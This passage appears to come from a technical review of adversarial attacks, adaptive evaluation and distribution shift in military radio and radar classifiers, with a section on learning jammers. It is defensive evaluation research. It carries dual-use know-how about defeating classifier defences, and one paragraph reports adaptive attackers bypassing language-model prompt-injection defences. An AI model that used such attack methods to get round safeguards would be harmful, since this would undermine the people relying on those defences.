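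A classifier can also be designed to reject a signal instead of labelling it. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025), a second classifier scores the internal features that VT-CNN2 computes for each signal and rejects the signal if its best score is below a threshold. Against a universal perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB, accuracy on RadioML 2016.10a signals was almost 20% higher than without the defence. The system also rejected 10% of the clean signals that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. If one signal in a hundred were under attack, at least nine in ten rejections would be false alarms.

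The group's later design builds attack detection into the classifier. In *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer an extra input, an "indicator token" that gathers information from the whole signal. A small output stage uses the token to classify the signal as clean or attacked. Training includes projected gradient attacks and gives this classification nine times as much weight as identifying the modulation. When the model detects an attack, the operator can skip demodulation or switch to a conventional classifier.

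At a PNR of 0 dB, projected gradient attacks got past this system 32% of the time, in that it neither labelled the signal correctly nor raised an alarm. They got past an undefended transformer and the three other defences in the comparison almost every time. The system processed a thousand signals in 0.21 seconds, the same as the undefended transformer, while the earlier rejection system took 2.43 seconds.

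### What the testers attacked

An attack that accounts for the defence has to target the whole system, including any denoiser, rejection rule or alarm. The studies differ a good deal in how fully their attacks do this.

| Defence | What the testers computed the attack against |
|---|---|
| Two-step adversarial training | The original network, before retraining |
| Adversarially trained radar classifier | The defended network, by one method |
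| Attention-based distillation | The defended network, by two methods |
| Neural rejection | The network and the rejection rule together |
| Indicator token | The classifier and the alarm together |
| Denoising | No attack through the denoiser described |

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler write that their defence helps even when the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the defender". The attacker they describe steals the original network, with all its weights, but keeps using perturbations computed for that network after the defender retrains. The retrained classifiers were trained on perturbations of this kind, which would help explain why the classifiers did so much worse against DeepFool.

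The denoising results show signs of the same problem. Researchers use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes refined forms of projected gradient descent, because it usually does more damage than the plain form. Yet with the changes limited to 0.1, the denoising defence scored 46.7% against AutoAttack and only 42.3% against plain projected gradient descent. This is much easier to explain if both attacks targeted the classifier alone rather than the whole system. DeepFool perturbations stop just past the point where the classifier's label changes, so almost any later processing can undo them. The defence's best scores may therefore be a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who knew about the denoiser.

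The tests of rejection and of the indicator token were better because the attacker had to cause a wrong label and also keep the system from rejecting the signal or raising the alarm. But the rejection study used only universal perturbations. When the same group later attacked a rejection system with perturbations computed for each signal, at the same PNR of 0 dB, nearly all of them succeeded.

The attack on the indicator token adds the two goals with equal weight. An attacker who tried other weights, or worked on whichever goal was not yet met, might do better than 32%.

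### Why defences fall when the attacker adapts

A simple linear example shows how much testing against a fixed attack can overstate a defence's robustness. Suppose clean signals occupy only 64 of the 256 dimensions of a block, a denoiser keeps those 64 and discards the rest, and the classifier is equally sensitive in all 256. If an attacker ignores the denoiser and sends a perturbation along the gradient, only a quarter of its energy falls in the surviving dimensions, and the loss rises by a quarter as much as it would without the denoiser. An attacker who knows about the denoiser puts all the energy into the surviving dimensions, and the loss rises by half as much as it would without the denoiser.

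A tester using the first attack would conclude that the attacker needs four times the amplitude, or 12 dB more power, to do the same damage as without the denoiser. The denoiser in this example does help, but the informed attacker needs only twice the amplitude, or 6 dB more power. A neural denoiser may help less, because small changes to its input in some directions can also produce large changes in its output.

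Some defences look strong because their gradient is hard to compute, for instance when they add random noise or run the input through a network dozens of times. An attacker can average the gradient over many random runs, or replace the difficult stage with a simple approximation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore argues that anyone proposing a defence must also attempt an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete. It also recommends counting a defence as beaten on an input if any of the attacks succeeds there. If one attack fools 40 signals in a hundred and another fools a different 30, accuracy is 60% and 70% against each attack separately, but only 30% when both are counted.

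Testing a defence with an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee that the attack is a good one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the defences' original evaluations had included attempts at adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

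The closest parallel to the radio denoiser is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes the noise and any perturbation together. Its original paper, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), already found much higher accuracy under standard attacks than under adaptive ones. It reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but later researchers found that this was an overestimate, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The full gradient had taken too much memory to compute, and *ADBM* (2024) obtained it by recomputing intermediate steps to save memory. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack using smooth, natural-looking changes cut the accuracy of two purification methods, one of them a single-step denoiser, to 0.0%. Those changes did not have to stay within the usual size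 limit, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 70.64%.

The October 2026 radio denoiser adds no random noise and runs once per signal, so it lacks both of the features that made purification hard to test. The denoiser and classifier together form one ordinary network, which anyone with a copy could attack with standard software, probably in an afternoon.

Defences for language models have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although earlier evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported that defences with low failure rates on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time against attackers who revised their attempts.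 *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that a guard that stopped a fixed attack almost every time failed about one time in three once the attacker adapted. Text differs from radio, but in all three studies the attacker could learn from a defence that did not change.

Some image researchers now treat the adaptive test as the measure of robustness. *NADD* (2026), another purification paper, uses the term "robust accuracy" only for results against adaptive attacks. Practice in radio is mixed. The group behind the rejection and indicator-token papers attacks its own defences, while others run standard attacks at a fixed list of strengths. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), which proposes a modulation classifier meant to handle both attacks and new conditions, lists five general-purpose attacks, none designed around a particular defence. In radar, the ARMOR test attacks the defended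 network, but it uses a single method and changes pixels directly. No study here reports attacks by an outside team trying to break the defence.

Adaptive tests are rare partly because they take skill. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate them. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), AI agents working alone broke only 13% to 21% of real published defences. AI systems have since become much better at such work, so lack of expertise is a weaker excuse for skipping the tests and less of an obstacle to an enemy.

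### The case for a modest defence

A defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of the system may still be useful in the field. An enemy usually doesn't have the classifier, can't see its outputs and has to prepare perturbations in advance. These limits weaken the attack, and the receiver effects that Flowers and colleagues simulated would weaken it further, so a defence that halves the remaining effect could be enough.

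The distillation study provides the strongest quantitative evidence for this argument. The testers computed projected gradient attacks on substitute transformers of different sizes, then applied these attacks to the defended and undefended networks at a PNR of −10 dB.

| Network | Accuracy when the attacker has the network | Accuracy when the attacker has a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | About 37% | About 64% |
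| Distilled transformer | About 63% | 80% |

The defence recovered much of the accuracy lost to the attacker with a substitute. However, the paper reports only the substitutes' dimensions and doesn't mention giving them the same defensive training. An attacker who knew of the defence would train a substitute the same way, and the 80% figure might not hold. As in the earlier transfer tests, the attacker also had the defender's dataset.

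Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that an attack lost strength when the attacker's network differed in design from the classifier, and even when only its random starting point differed. Attacks made with little or no knowledge of the classifier still did significant damage. Against a protocol classifier that reads 512 samples, an attack remained effective when half of the perturbation was missing.

The attacker probably has more time than this argument allows. Nasr and colleagues put no cap on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure. That standard seems harsh when the attacker is a jammer with microseconds to respond. But a universal perturbation needs computing only once, perhaps months before the battle, and an enemy can then use it until the receiver changes. The enemy can also keep working on new attacks for as long as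 the receiver's software stays the same.

Secrecy is a legitimate part of a military defence, provided there is a plan for when the enemy captures a receiver. After a capture, results that assume an uninformed attacker no longer apply.

### A test that could settle it

An experiment could measure how much a defence helps against each kind of attacker. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did something similar for nine image defences, measuring how well each withstood increasingly strong adaptive attackers that lacked the network's parameters. A radio version would compare two receivers that differ only in the defence, both adjusted to have the same accuracy on clean signals and to reject the same share of them.

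Three teams would attack both receivers. The first would have only public data and whatever it could intercept. The second would also have a full description of the defence, and the third would have a working copy, as if from a captured receiver. Each team would have the same few weeks and unlimited computing, but would have to transmit over a real path, in real time and at a fixed power. Each would get a second round after seeing its first results. As a control, the teams would also send random noise at the same power. A signal would count as lost to a team if any of that team's attacks fooled the receiver.

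If the defended receiver does clearly better against the team with the working copy, the defence is robust to the best attack that team could find. If it does better only against the less informed teams, the defence depends on secrecy, and the operator needs a plan for replacing it after a receiver is captured. If it does no better against any team, the defence lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness to these attacks.

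If a receiver withstands 300 independent attacks without an error, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those 300. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) studies an attacker who observes the certification and then switches attacks, and sets bounds on what testing before deployment can guarantee by itself. The teams would therefore need to attack the receiver again whenever the defence changes, and at intervals even when it doesn't, because attackers' methods will have improved.

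## Accuracy on signals unlike the training data

Distribution shift can make a classifier fail even when nobody is attacking it. Testers measure the effect by training a model under one set of conditions, the source domain, and finding how much its accuracy drops under another, the target domain.

Five changes matter most in electronic warfare: a move from simulated to real signals, a different receiver, a new day or place, a type of emitter missing from the training set, and new jammer settings.

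A test of accuracy on unfamiliar signals is misleading if the training and test conditions overlap. Public collections of drone signals usually consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments. If the tester divides the segments at random, segments from one recording end up in both the training set and the test set, and a classifier can score well by recognising the recording instead of the drone. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) shows that this inflates scores most when there are few recordings compared with the number of features the classifier uses, because the classifier can then memorise a label for each recording. An operator could buy a detector advertised at 99% accuracy and find that it does little better than guessing in a new environment. Holding back whole recordings for the test avoids the problem.

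### From simulated signals to real ones

Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, trained a convolutional network on the simulated RadioML 2018.01A dataset and tested it on real transmissions of the same 24 modulations. Their real dataset, ModForge, holds nearly three million blocks of 1,024 I/Q samples, produced by four software-defined radios at around 2.45 GHz. Three radios transmitted while the fourth received, and the roles rotated so that every radio sent every modulation.

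The network correctly classified 61.4% of simulated signals kept out of training, averaged over SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, and more than 90% at high SNR. It correctly classified 23.2% of the real transmissions, compared with about 4% for random guessing, and gave the same few labels to many different modulations.

Accuracy rose with SNR on the simulated signals but showed no clear rise on the real ones. Noise therefore can't be the main cause of the errors on real signals, and an operator who moved the antenna closer for a stronger signal would see little improvement.

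The experiment doesn't separate the other possible causes, since oscillators, amplifiers, reflections and signal settings may all differ from the simulation at once. A single ordinary hardware error can be enough to reduce accuracy. In *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020), a network trained on 1,024-sample signals without frequency offsets began to lose accuracy at a relative offset of 0.0001 and broke down at 0.01. Training on signals with offsets restored its accuracy. At 2.45 GHz, a mismatch of two parts in a million between two oscillators is about 0.0003 of ModForge's sampling rate.

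Joly and colleagues then retrained the network on real recordings from three receivers, using from 0.1% to 100% of them, and tested it on a fourth. The smallest share is roughly 1,900 blocks, or 80 per modulation, if the receivers contributed equally. At every share, the network pretrained on simulated signals matched or beat one trained only on real signals, and its advantage was clearest when real data were scarce. Simulated data are thus a useful starting point, though they were a poor substitute for real recordings here.

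All of this took place in one shielded room of 180 square metres, with almost no outside interference, no movement and no uncontrolled transmitters. The reserved receiver stood in the same room as the others, so the test did not measure accuracy in a new place. Recovering accuracy through retraining would probably be harder in the field, where the available recordings may not match the place where the receiver is used.

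### Training on synthetic signals alone

Networks trained on more varied simulated signals can transfer better. In *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition*, Henneke and Kurth (2025) invented 1,000 radio protocols with random modulations, frame structures and synchronisation patterns, and added simulated frequency errors, reflections and noise to every signal. Their network turns each signal into 128 numbers and is trained to make these numbers similar for signals from the same protocol and different for signals from different protocols.

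The network was tested on 880 real bursts of 18 types, mostly drone control and video links, none of which it had seen in training. It had to judge whether the two bursts in every possible pair were of the same type. At a threshold that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of different types, the best network design correctly matched about 58% of same-type pairs, compared with at most 24% for hand-designed features.

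This is an easier task than naming a modulation. The original recordings were also strong, with an SNR above 23 dB. Henneke and Kurth supplied each type at a fixed sampling rate suited to its bandwidth, but a receiver would first have to measure that bandwidth. They still needed labelled real recordings to name the types. A small classifier trained on the 128 numbers did about as well as large networks trained directly on the real signals.

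Bara, Bariah and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Analyzer*, tested RF-GPT, a model that describes pictures of the spectrum in words and was trained only on simulated ones. They gave it live signals received in Abu Dhabi and scored its answers on five properties, including bandwidth class and whether signals overlapped. RF-GPT got four or five of these right on each of five ordinary scenes, while two general-purpose models often reported no signal.

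RF-GPT was much worse at naming technologies. It described FM radio as a satellite television standard but still earned full marks because both count as broadcasting. When Bara and colleagues put a Bluetooth mouse in a shielding bag to weaken its signal, RF-GPT scored two out of five and reported two overlapping signals when there was only one. An opponent could produce a similarly faint signal by transmitting at lower power.

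### New receivers, days and distances

RF fingerprinting is especially vulnerable to shift because differences between transmitters of the same model are tiny, and the receiver or signal path can easily add larger ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, trained six kinds of network on each of five datasets and tested them under changed conditions. Accuracy fell by 38.7 percentage points on average. The table shows results averaged over the six networks. Its last column gives the share of answers that were wrong when a network was at least 90% confident.

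| Dataset | Transmitters | What changed | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, changed | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 12 | Distance | 88% | 13% | 83.9% |
| WiSig | 120 | Day | 89% | 45% | 45.4% |
| LoRa | 25 | Day | 52% | 18% | 51.9% |
| Bluetooth | 18 | Place | 95% | 61% | 13.7% |
| NetSTAR | 20 | Day | 49% | 44% | 3.0% |

The ORACLE networks were trained on signals recorded at 8, 20, 32 and 50 feet and tested on the same transmitters at 14, 26, 38 and 44 feet. Most did little better than guessing, even though every test distance lay between two training distances. Accuracy on NetSTAR hardly changed on new days, and two of the six networks did slightly better. Accuracy under the training conditions was a poor guide to which network to choose. On ORACLE, the transformer was the best of the six at familiar distances and among the worst at new ones.

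Liu and colleagues trained each network with one random seed and gave it only 256 samples at a time, so a system that combined many packets might do better. But other experiments also found large drops in accuracy. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% between environments, and other work in which a small change in the receiver lowered it by about 20%.

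Acting only on a network's confident answers does not rule out errors, because the network divides 100% confidence among the transmitters it was trained on even when none of them fits the signal well. Liu and colleagues added up to four further checks, such as whether the answer survives small changes to the signal, and used a language model to choose which checks to run. Averaged over the datasets, the checks discarded 40% of the confident answers and cut the error rate among those that remained from 39.6% to 32.4%. On ORACLE, they discarded almost half of the confident answers, and 83.2% of the rest were still wrong.

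Domain adaptation tries to make the model insensitive to the shift. In one common version, a second small network learns to predict which receiver made a recording, and the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. This makes the main network less likely to rely on traces of the receiver. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) applies a more elaborate version. When networks were trained on one day's signals and tested on the next day's, accuracy was 60.4% with ordinary training, 64.1% with the common version and 68.2% with the new one, which still got almost a third of the answers wrong.

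Radar has lacked public data for testing systems on signals unlike their training data. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, contains pulses from 12 software-defined radios bought in one batch. The team recorded the pulses on four receiver channels with different antennas and amplifiers, repeated the recordings the next day, and repeated them again after heating the transmitters on a 70 °C hot plate.

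The results published so far cover only a single channel and session, with comparisons across channels, days and temperatures left for future work. The best network separated the 12 radios almost perfectly at an SNR of 25 dB but did no better than chance at 0 dB. The 25 dB result is somewhat inflated because the test pulses were used to decide when to stop training.

### Jamming with unfamiliar settings

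An opponent can most directly make signals differ from the training data by changing a jammer's settings. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, studied networks that identify aircraft from a high-resolution range profile (HRRP), a plot of echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight. An interrupted sampling repeater jammer records a short slice of the radar's pulse, sends it back, and repeats the cycle throughout the pulse. The radar can cut out the slices where the jamming is strong. But because the pulse sweeps steadily through a band of frequencies, each cut also removes some frequencies, and the regular gaps create ghost copies of the aircraft in the profile.

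The spacing of the ghosts depends on the jammer's timing. The radar in this study sweeps 320 MHz in 100 microseconds, or 3.2 MHz per microsecond. If the jamming cycle lasts 1 microsecond, the gaps recur every 3.2 MHz and the ghosts appear about 47 metres apart. If it lasts 2 microseconds, the ghosts are 23 metres apart, less than the length of a large bomber, so they overlap the real profile. Changing the cycle therefore changes the distortion in the plot the network receives, even for the same aircraft.

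Sun and colleagues trained on 15 of 21 settings and tested on the other six. The settings were 20 combinations of jammer timings and one case without jamming. The simulated data covered six aircraft, mostly military, and the measured data covered five types of airliner. Their network also receives a calculation of how the same gaps would distort a single ideal point, which helps it tell the distortion from the aircraft. They compared it with five existing networks.

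| Network | Simulated, familiar settings | Simulated, unfamiliar | Measured, familiar | Measured, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 97.2% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 89.0% |
| ITAViT | 94.6% | 74.8% | 94.2% | 80.3% |
| SAN | 93.4% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 81.8% |
| ConvLSTM | 90.5% | 67.7% | 88.3% | 72.0% |
| TACNN | 93.3% | 66.0% | 94.5% | 78.9% |
| TARAN | 87.7% | 64.7% | 92.6% | 73.6% |

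The new network made more than five times as many errors on simulated aircraft when the settings were unfamiliar, and about four times as many on measured aircraft. It still lost much less accuracy than the others. The networks differed much less on familiar settings. TACNN and SAN were almost level on familiar simulated jamming, but SAN was 4.5 points better on unfamiliar jamming. Removing the calculated distortion from the new network lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points on familiar settings, but by 3.7 points on unfamiliar ones.

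The test was fairly mild. Each of the 5,661 measured profiles appears under every jamming setting, so the team almost certainly added the jamming in software. All the settings come from one grid with steps of 0.3 microseconds, so an unfamiliar setting may be very close to one used in training. The test on unfamiliar settings also seems to include views of the aircraft that the network had trained on with other jamming. A jammer that switched to a different technique would be a harder case.

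At Jammertest, an outdoor event in Norway where organisers transmit real satellite-navigation jamming, researchers trained models to identify the waveform, bandwidth and strength of the interference. *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate within one test area but much less accurate in another with different terrain, receiver configuration and jamming waveforms. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025) found a similar mismatch between recordings from controlled rooms and from real settings such as German highways, and used domain adaptation to reduce it.

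### Radar images and the ground around the target

In radar images, a vehicle's surroundings can change more than the vehicle does. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that networks classify MSTAR images better than chance even when the images contain only ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, the middle of every MSTAR image was blanked, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

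The study repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicles in five scenes. Accuracy was 63.3% with the vehicles blanked out, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The 63.3% figure may be inflated because the official split assigns images at random, so neighbouring views of one parked vehicle can appear in both the training and test sets.

A different split uses scenes of sandstone and bare soil for training and scenes of a factory, an urban area and woodland for testing. Accuracy was 96.8% on unused images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8% when the network's input was limited to a square around the vehicle, so the wider background had caused some of the errors.

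But removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground, since the square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills only about a third of it. How the vehicle's echo interacts with its surroundings may also change. The result supports the claim that networks rely on the background, but it doesn't show that the background explains most of the failure.

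Pretraining on radar images didn't help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, was more accurate than the ordinary network at identifying vehicles from images that didn't show them (79.2% on MSTAR) and less accurate in the new scenes (16.8%).

Accuracy also depends on the steepness of the radar's view. With the same number of training images in every case, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading those images over more angles didn't help, because it left fewer at the angle that mattered most.

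Armed forces rarely have radar images of an enemy vehicle from every angle, so engineers simulate them. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) states that models trained on simulated images generalise poorly to real measurements. It tries training on the output of two simulators that work on different principles, to try to cover more of what a real radar records.

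The usual benchmark, SAMPLE, makes the task look easier than it is. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that SAMPLE's creators used detailed knowledge of each vehicle to match every simulated image to a real one, and that the dataset covers only 70 degrees of viewing direction and includes no variants of any vehicle. An enemy vehicle carrying different equipment would match its simulated model less closely. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that the simulated backgrounds are more benign than the measured ones, which matters for networks that use the background.

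### Recognising that a signal is unknown

All the classifiers described above must choose from a fixed list of signal types. Open-set recognition adds the option of answering "unknown". Military receivers need it because an opponent's newest radar won't be on the list.

Without that option, gaps in the training data lead to wrong names. The vehicle study trained a network on images of 40 vehicles from one angle and of only 30 of them from a second angle, then tested it at the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the ten vehicles it had not seen from the second angle 9.0% of the time, compared with an accuracy of 22.4% when it was trained without second-angle images of any vehicle. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten as one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned that any image from the second angle must show a vehicle it had seen from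 there. It recognised those 30 vehicles 68.6% of the time, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The study suggests a simple safeguard that doesn't require a better network. Because the radar's viewing angle is known, the system can pass an image to a human analyst whenever the library has no images of a candidate vehicle from a nearby angle.

A rejection option can work well on signals from the receiver used in training and fail on signals from another. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify 37 Wi-Fi transmitters from one receiver's signals, then tested them on a second receiver's signals, which included 77 unknown transmitters. Every method had 20 labelled samples of each known transmitter from the second receiver. The table shows how often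 each method identified the known transmitters correctly, and how many unknown ones it accepted when its threshold was set to accept 90% of the known ones.

| Method | Known transmitters named correctly | Unknown accepted, new receiver | Unknown accepted, original receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 76.6% | 75.8% | 25.7% |
| Domain-adversarial training with a rejection rule | 90.1% | 29.7% | 21.2% |
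| MeDAE | 84.5% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Yao and colleagues | 90.9% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The domain-adversarial method identified known transmitters almost as accurately as the best method but accepted six times as many unknown ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that making signals from two receivers look alike can also make unknown transmitters look more like known ones. Their own method stabilizes both the network's labels and its confidence.

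The 90% threshold in the table comes from the known test signals, which an operator wouldn't have. When Yao and colleagues set the threshold using only the original receiver, their method accepted 0.75% of unknown transmitters but also rejected a quarter of the legitimate ones.

*JointHRRP-Net* tests whether a network can reject unknown aircraft under jamming, using nine known and three unknown simulated aircraft. The network accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen known aircraft scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, was 90.5%. If both figures come from the same score, the network accepted at least 9% of the unknown aircraft, and perhaps many more. A commander would need the acceptance rate for unknown aircraft, because a false alarm and a missed new aircraft have very different consequences.

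### Shift as a tactic

An attacker needs the classifier, a substitute for it, or its outputs to compute a perturbation, but not to change a waveform or an operating habit. White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026), in *RadarML*, note that modern radars can already change frequency, bandwidth, pulse length, power and modulation from one pulse to the next. An opponent may make such changes for ordinary reasons and cause classification errors by accident.

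| Change | Who can make it | Accuracy before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jammer timing | The jammer's operator | 97% to 84% (simulated), 97% to 89% (measured) | Sun and colleagues |
| New ground around a vehicle | Whoever parks it | 97% to 23% | *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* |
| New distance to a transmitter | Either side | 88% to 13% | Liu and colleagues |
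| New viewing angle | Mainly the radar's operator | 83–89% to 57%, 39% or 26% | *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* |
| Real signals instead of simulated | The classifier's designer | 61% to 23% | Joly and colleagues |

Moving a vehicle or a transmitter requires no knowledge of the model, yet in these tests it lowered accuracy as much as many of the computed attacks did, including the four-reflector layouts of Lemeire and colleagues, which were tested on a different dataset.

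The evidence that an opponent could rely on this effect is weaker. Nobody in these studies chose a change in order to cause errors. The drop in fingerprinting accuracy ranged from 5 points on one dataset to 75 on another, and an opponent without feedback can't tell beforehand whether a change will cause a small drop or a large one, or choose which wrong label the system assigns.

The opponent's change also has to leave the signal useful. A jammer's timing affects how well it hides the aircraft, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure this effect. If the settings that most confuse the classifier also jam poorly, the opponent gains less than the accuracy figures suggest. For a parked vehicle, the change may have almost no drawback.

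Conventional systems also have this weakness. White and colleagues point out that conventional methods, which sort radar pulses by features such as frequency and pulse length, fail when a radar changes those features from pulse to pulse. The studies in the table didn't test a conventional recogniser on the same shifted signals. Henneke and Kurth did compare hand-designed features with a learned network on unfamiliar signals, and the network did much better. This is a reason to doubt that returning to older methods would solve the problem.

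The defender can record the new signals and retrain, and the ModForge results suggest that a few real, labelled recordings can improve accuracy a lot. Friendly transmitters can supply 20 labelled samples each when a new receiver arrives, but analysts have to work out what each enemy recording shows, often from other intelligence. A partial update may also reduce accuracy on whatever it leaves out. In the vehicle library, adding images of some vehicles under new conditions made the network worse at recognising the rest.

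An opponent who can see the defender's reaction has an advantage because it can keep the changes that work. The repeater-jamming study gives only a rough idea of what such an opponent could achieve, because Sun and colleagues report the average over all six unfamiliar settings, and the opponent would keep using the one that is worst for the radar.

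## Contests between learning jammers and learning receivers

An opponent can learn to jam a radar by watching how it reacts and repeating whatever works, and a computer can do this faster. Researchers have simulated contests between jammers that learn this way and radios or radars that also learn. Each side chooses a channel, a power level or a waveform, and its choice affects what the other side does next.

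### How a radio learns to avoid jamming

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward. It learns to prefer the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulated a very simple case in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*. Their radio observes only whether the jammer hit its last transmission, then chooses one of 101 power levels. Its reward is the data rate the link could support at that moment.

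The radio keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimates of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the radio has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (0.1 in this study) sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ (0.95) sets how much weight future rewards get. The radio usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one in case it is better. If there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead, and the method is called a deep Q-network.

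The jammer in this simulation does not learn. It transmits when it picks up a signal above a threshold, which doubles after any step in which it has jammed. A radio that always transmitted at full power achieved about 0.02 bits per second per hertz, while the learning radio averaged about 1.8 because it found a power low enough for the jammer to miss. Most of that gain did not require learning, since under the jammer's rule a radio fixed just below a fifth of full power would never have triggered it and would have achieved about 1.5. Learning helped mainly because the radio did not know the threshold and because the jammer moved. Each time the jammer came closer to the transmitter, the old power setting was high enough to trigger it, and the data rate collapsed until the radio had relearned.

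A cognitive radar uses the same loop to choose its waveforms. The radar of Wang, Han and colleagues is rewarded for waveforms that avoid the jamming. It chooses each waveform based on the type of jamming, which a classifier identifies, and the jammer's parameters, which a separate listening receiver measures.

### A game with five channels

Suppose a radio and a jammer each pick one of five channels at the same moment, over and over. The message gets through unless they pick the same one.

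A radio that always uses channel 3 loses every message once the jammer has noticed. Rotating through the channels in order doesn't help, because the jammer can learn the rotation too. If the radio instead picks among the five channels at random with equal probabilities, it is on the jammed channel one time in five whatever the jammer does, so 80% of its messages get through. No policy can guarantee more than that, since a jammer that picks the same way hits any radio one time in five. These two random policies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, and 80% is the value of the game.

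A radio trained against a jammer that sweeps through the channels in order can avoid it perfectly by always moving to the channel the jammer was just using, because a sweeping jammer never stays. The same policy fails every time against a jammer that sits on one channel.

| Radio's policy | Sweeping jammer | Jammer that stays put | Jammer that knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go where the jammer just was | 100% | 0% | 0% |
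| Pick at random, avoiding the jammer's last channel | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Pick at random from all five | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Training against one jammer raises the radio's score by exploiting that jammer's patterns, but a jammer with different patterns can then exploit the radio. The policy in the middle row makes a milder version of this tradeoff, giving up 5 points of guaranteed performance to beat the stationary jammer every time.

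When channels differ in quality, equal probabilities are no longer best. If one channel carries 10 units of data and another carries 5, a radio that splits its time equally can count on only 2.5 units, because the jammer will block the good channel. Using the poor channel two-thirds of the time guarantees 3.3 units, whichever channel the jammer blocks.

The guarantee holds only if the receiver has the random sequence in advance, usually by generating it from a secret key. An enemy who obtains the key can predict every hop. The guarantee also requires the jammer to commit to a channel before it detects which one the radio is using. If it can find the signal a tenth of the way into each transmission, it can jam the other nine-tenths.

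### Jammers with fixed habits

Most published gains come from exploiting an opponent's predictable behavior. Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, simulated a radio that switches among ten channels every 10 milliseconds. Against jammers that followed fixed patterns, pseudo-random hopping got about 65% of the traffic through, a standard deep Q-network 97% and their method nearly 100%. Their method adds a second network output that predicts which channels will be busy next.

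Sagduyu and colleagues also tested two channels, with a jammer that stays on its channel 80% of the time after a hit and moves 80% of the time after a miss. A radio that switched channels at every step would be hit only a fifth of the time, compared with half the time if it chose channels at random. A jammer that detected this pattern could hit the radio every time. Sagduyu and colleagues argue that policies trained as if the jammer ignored the radio fail once a sophisticated jammer adapts, but their own jammer reacts by a fixed rule.

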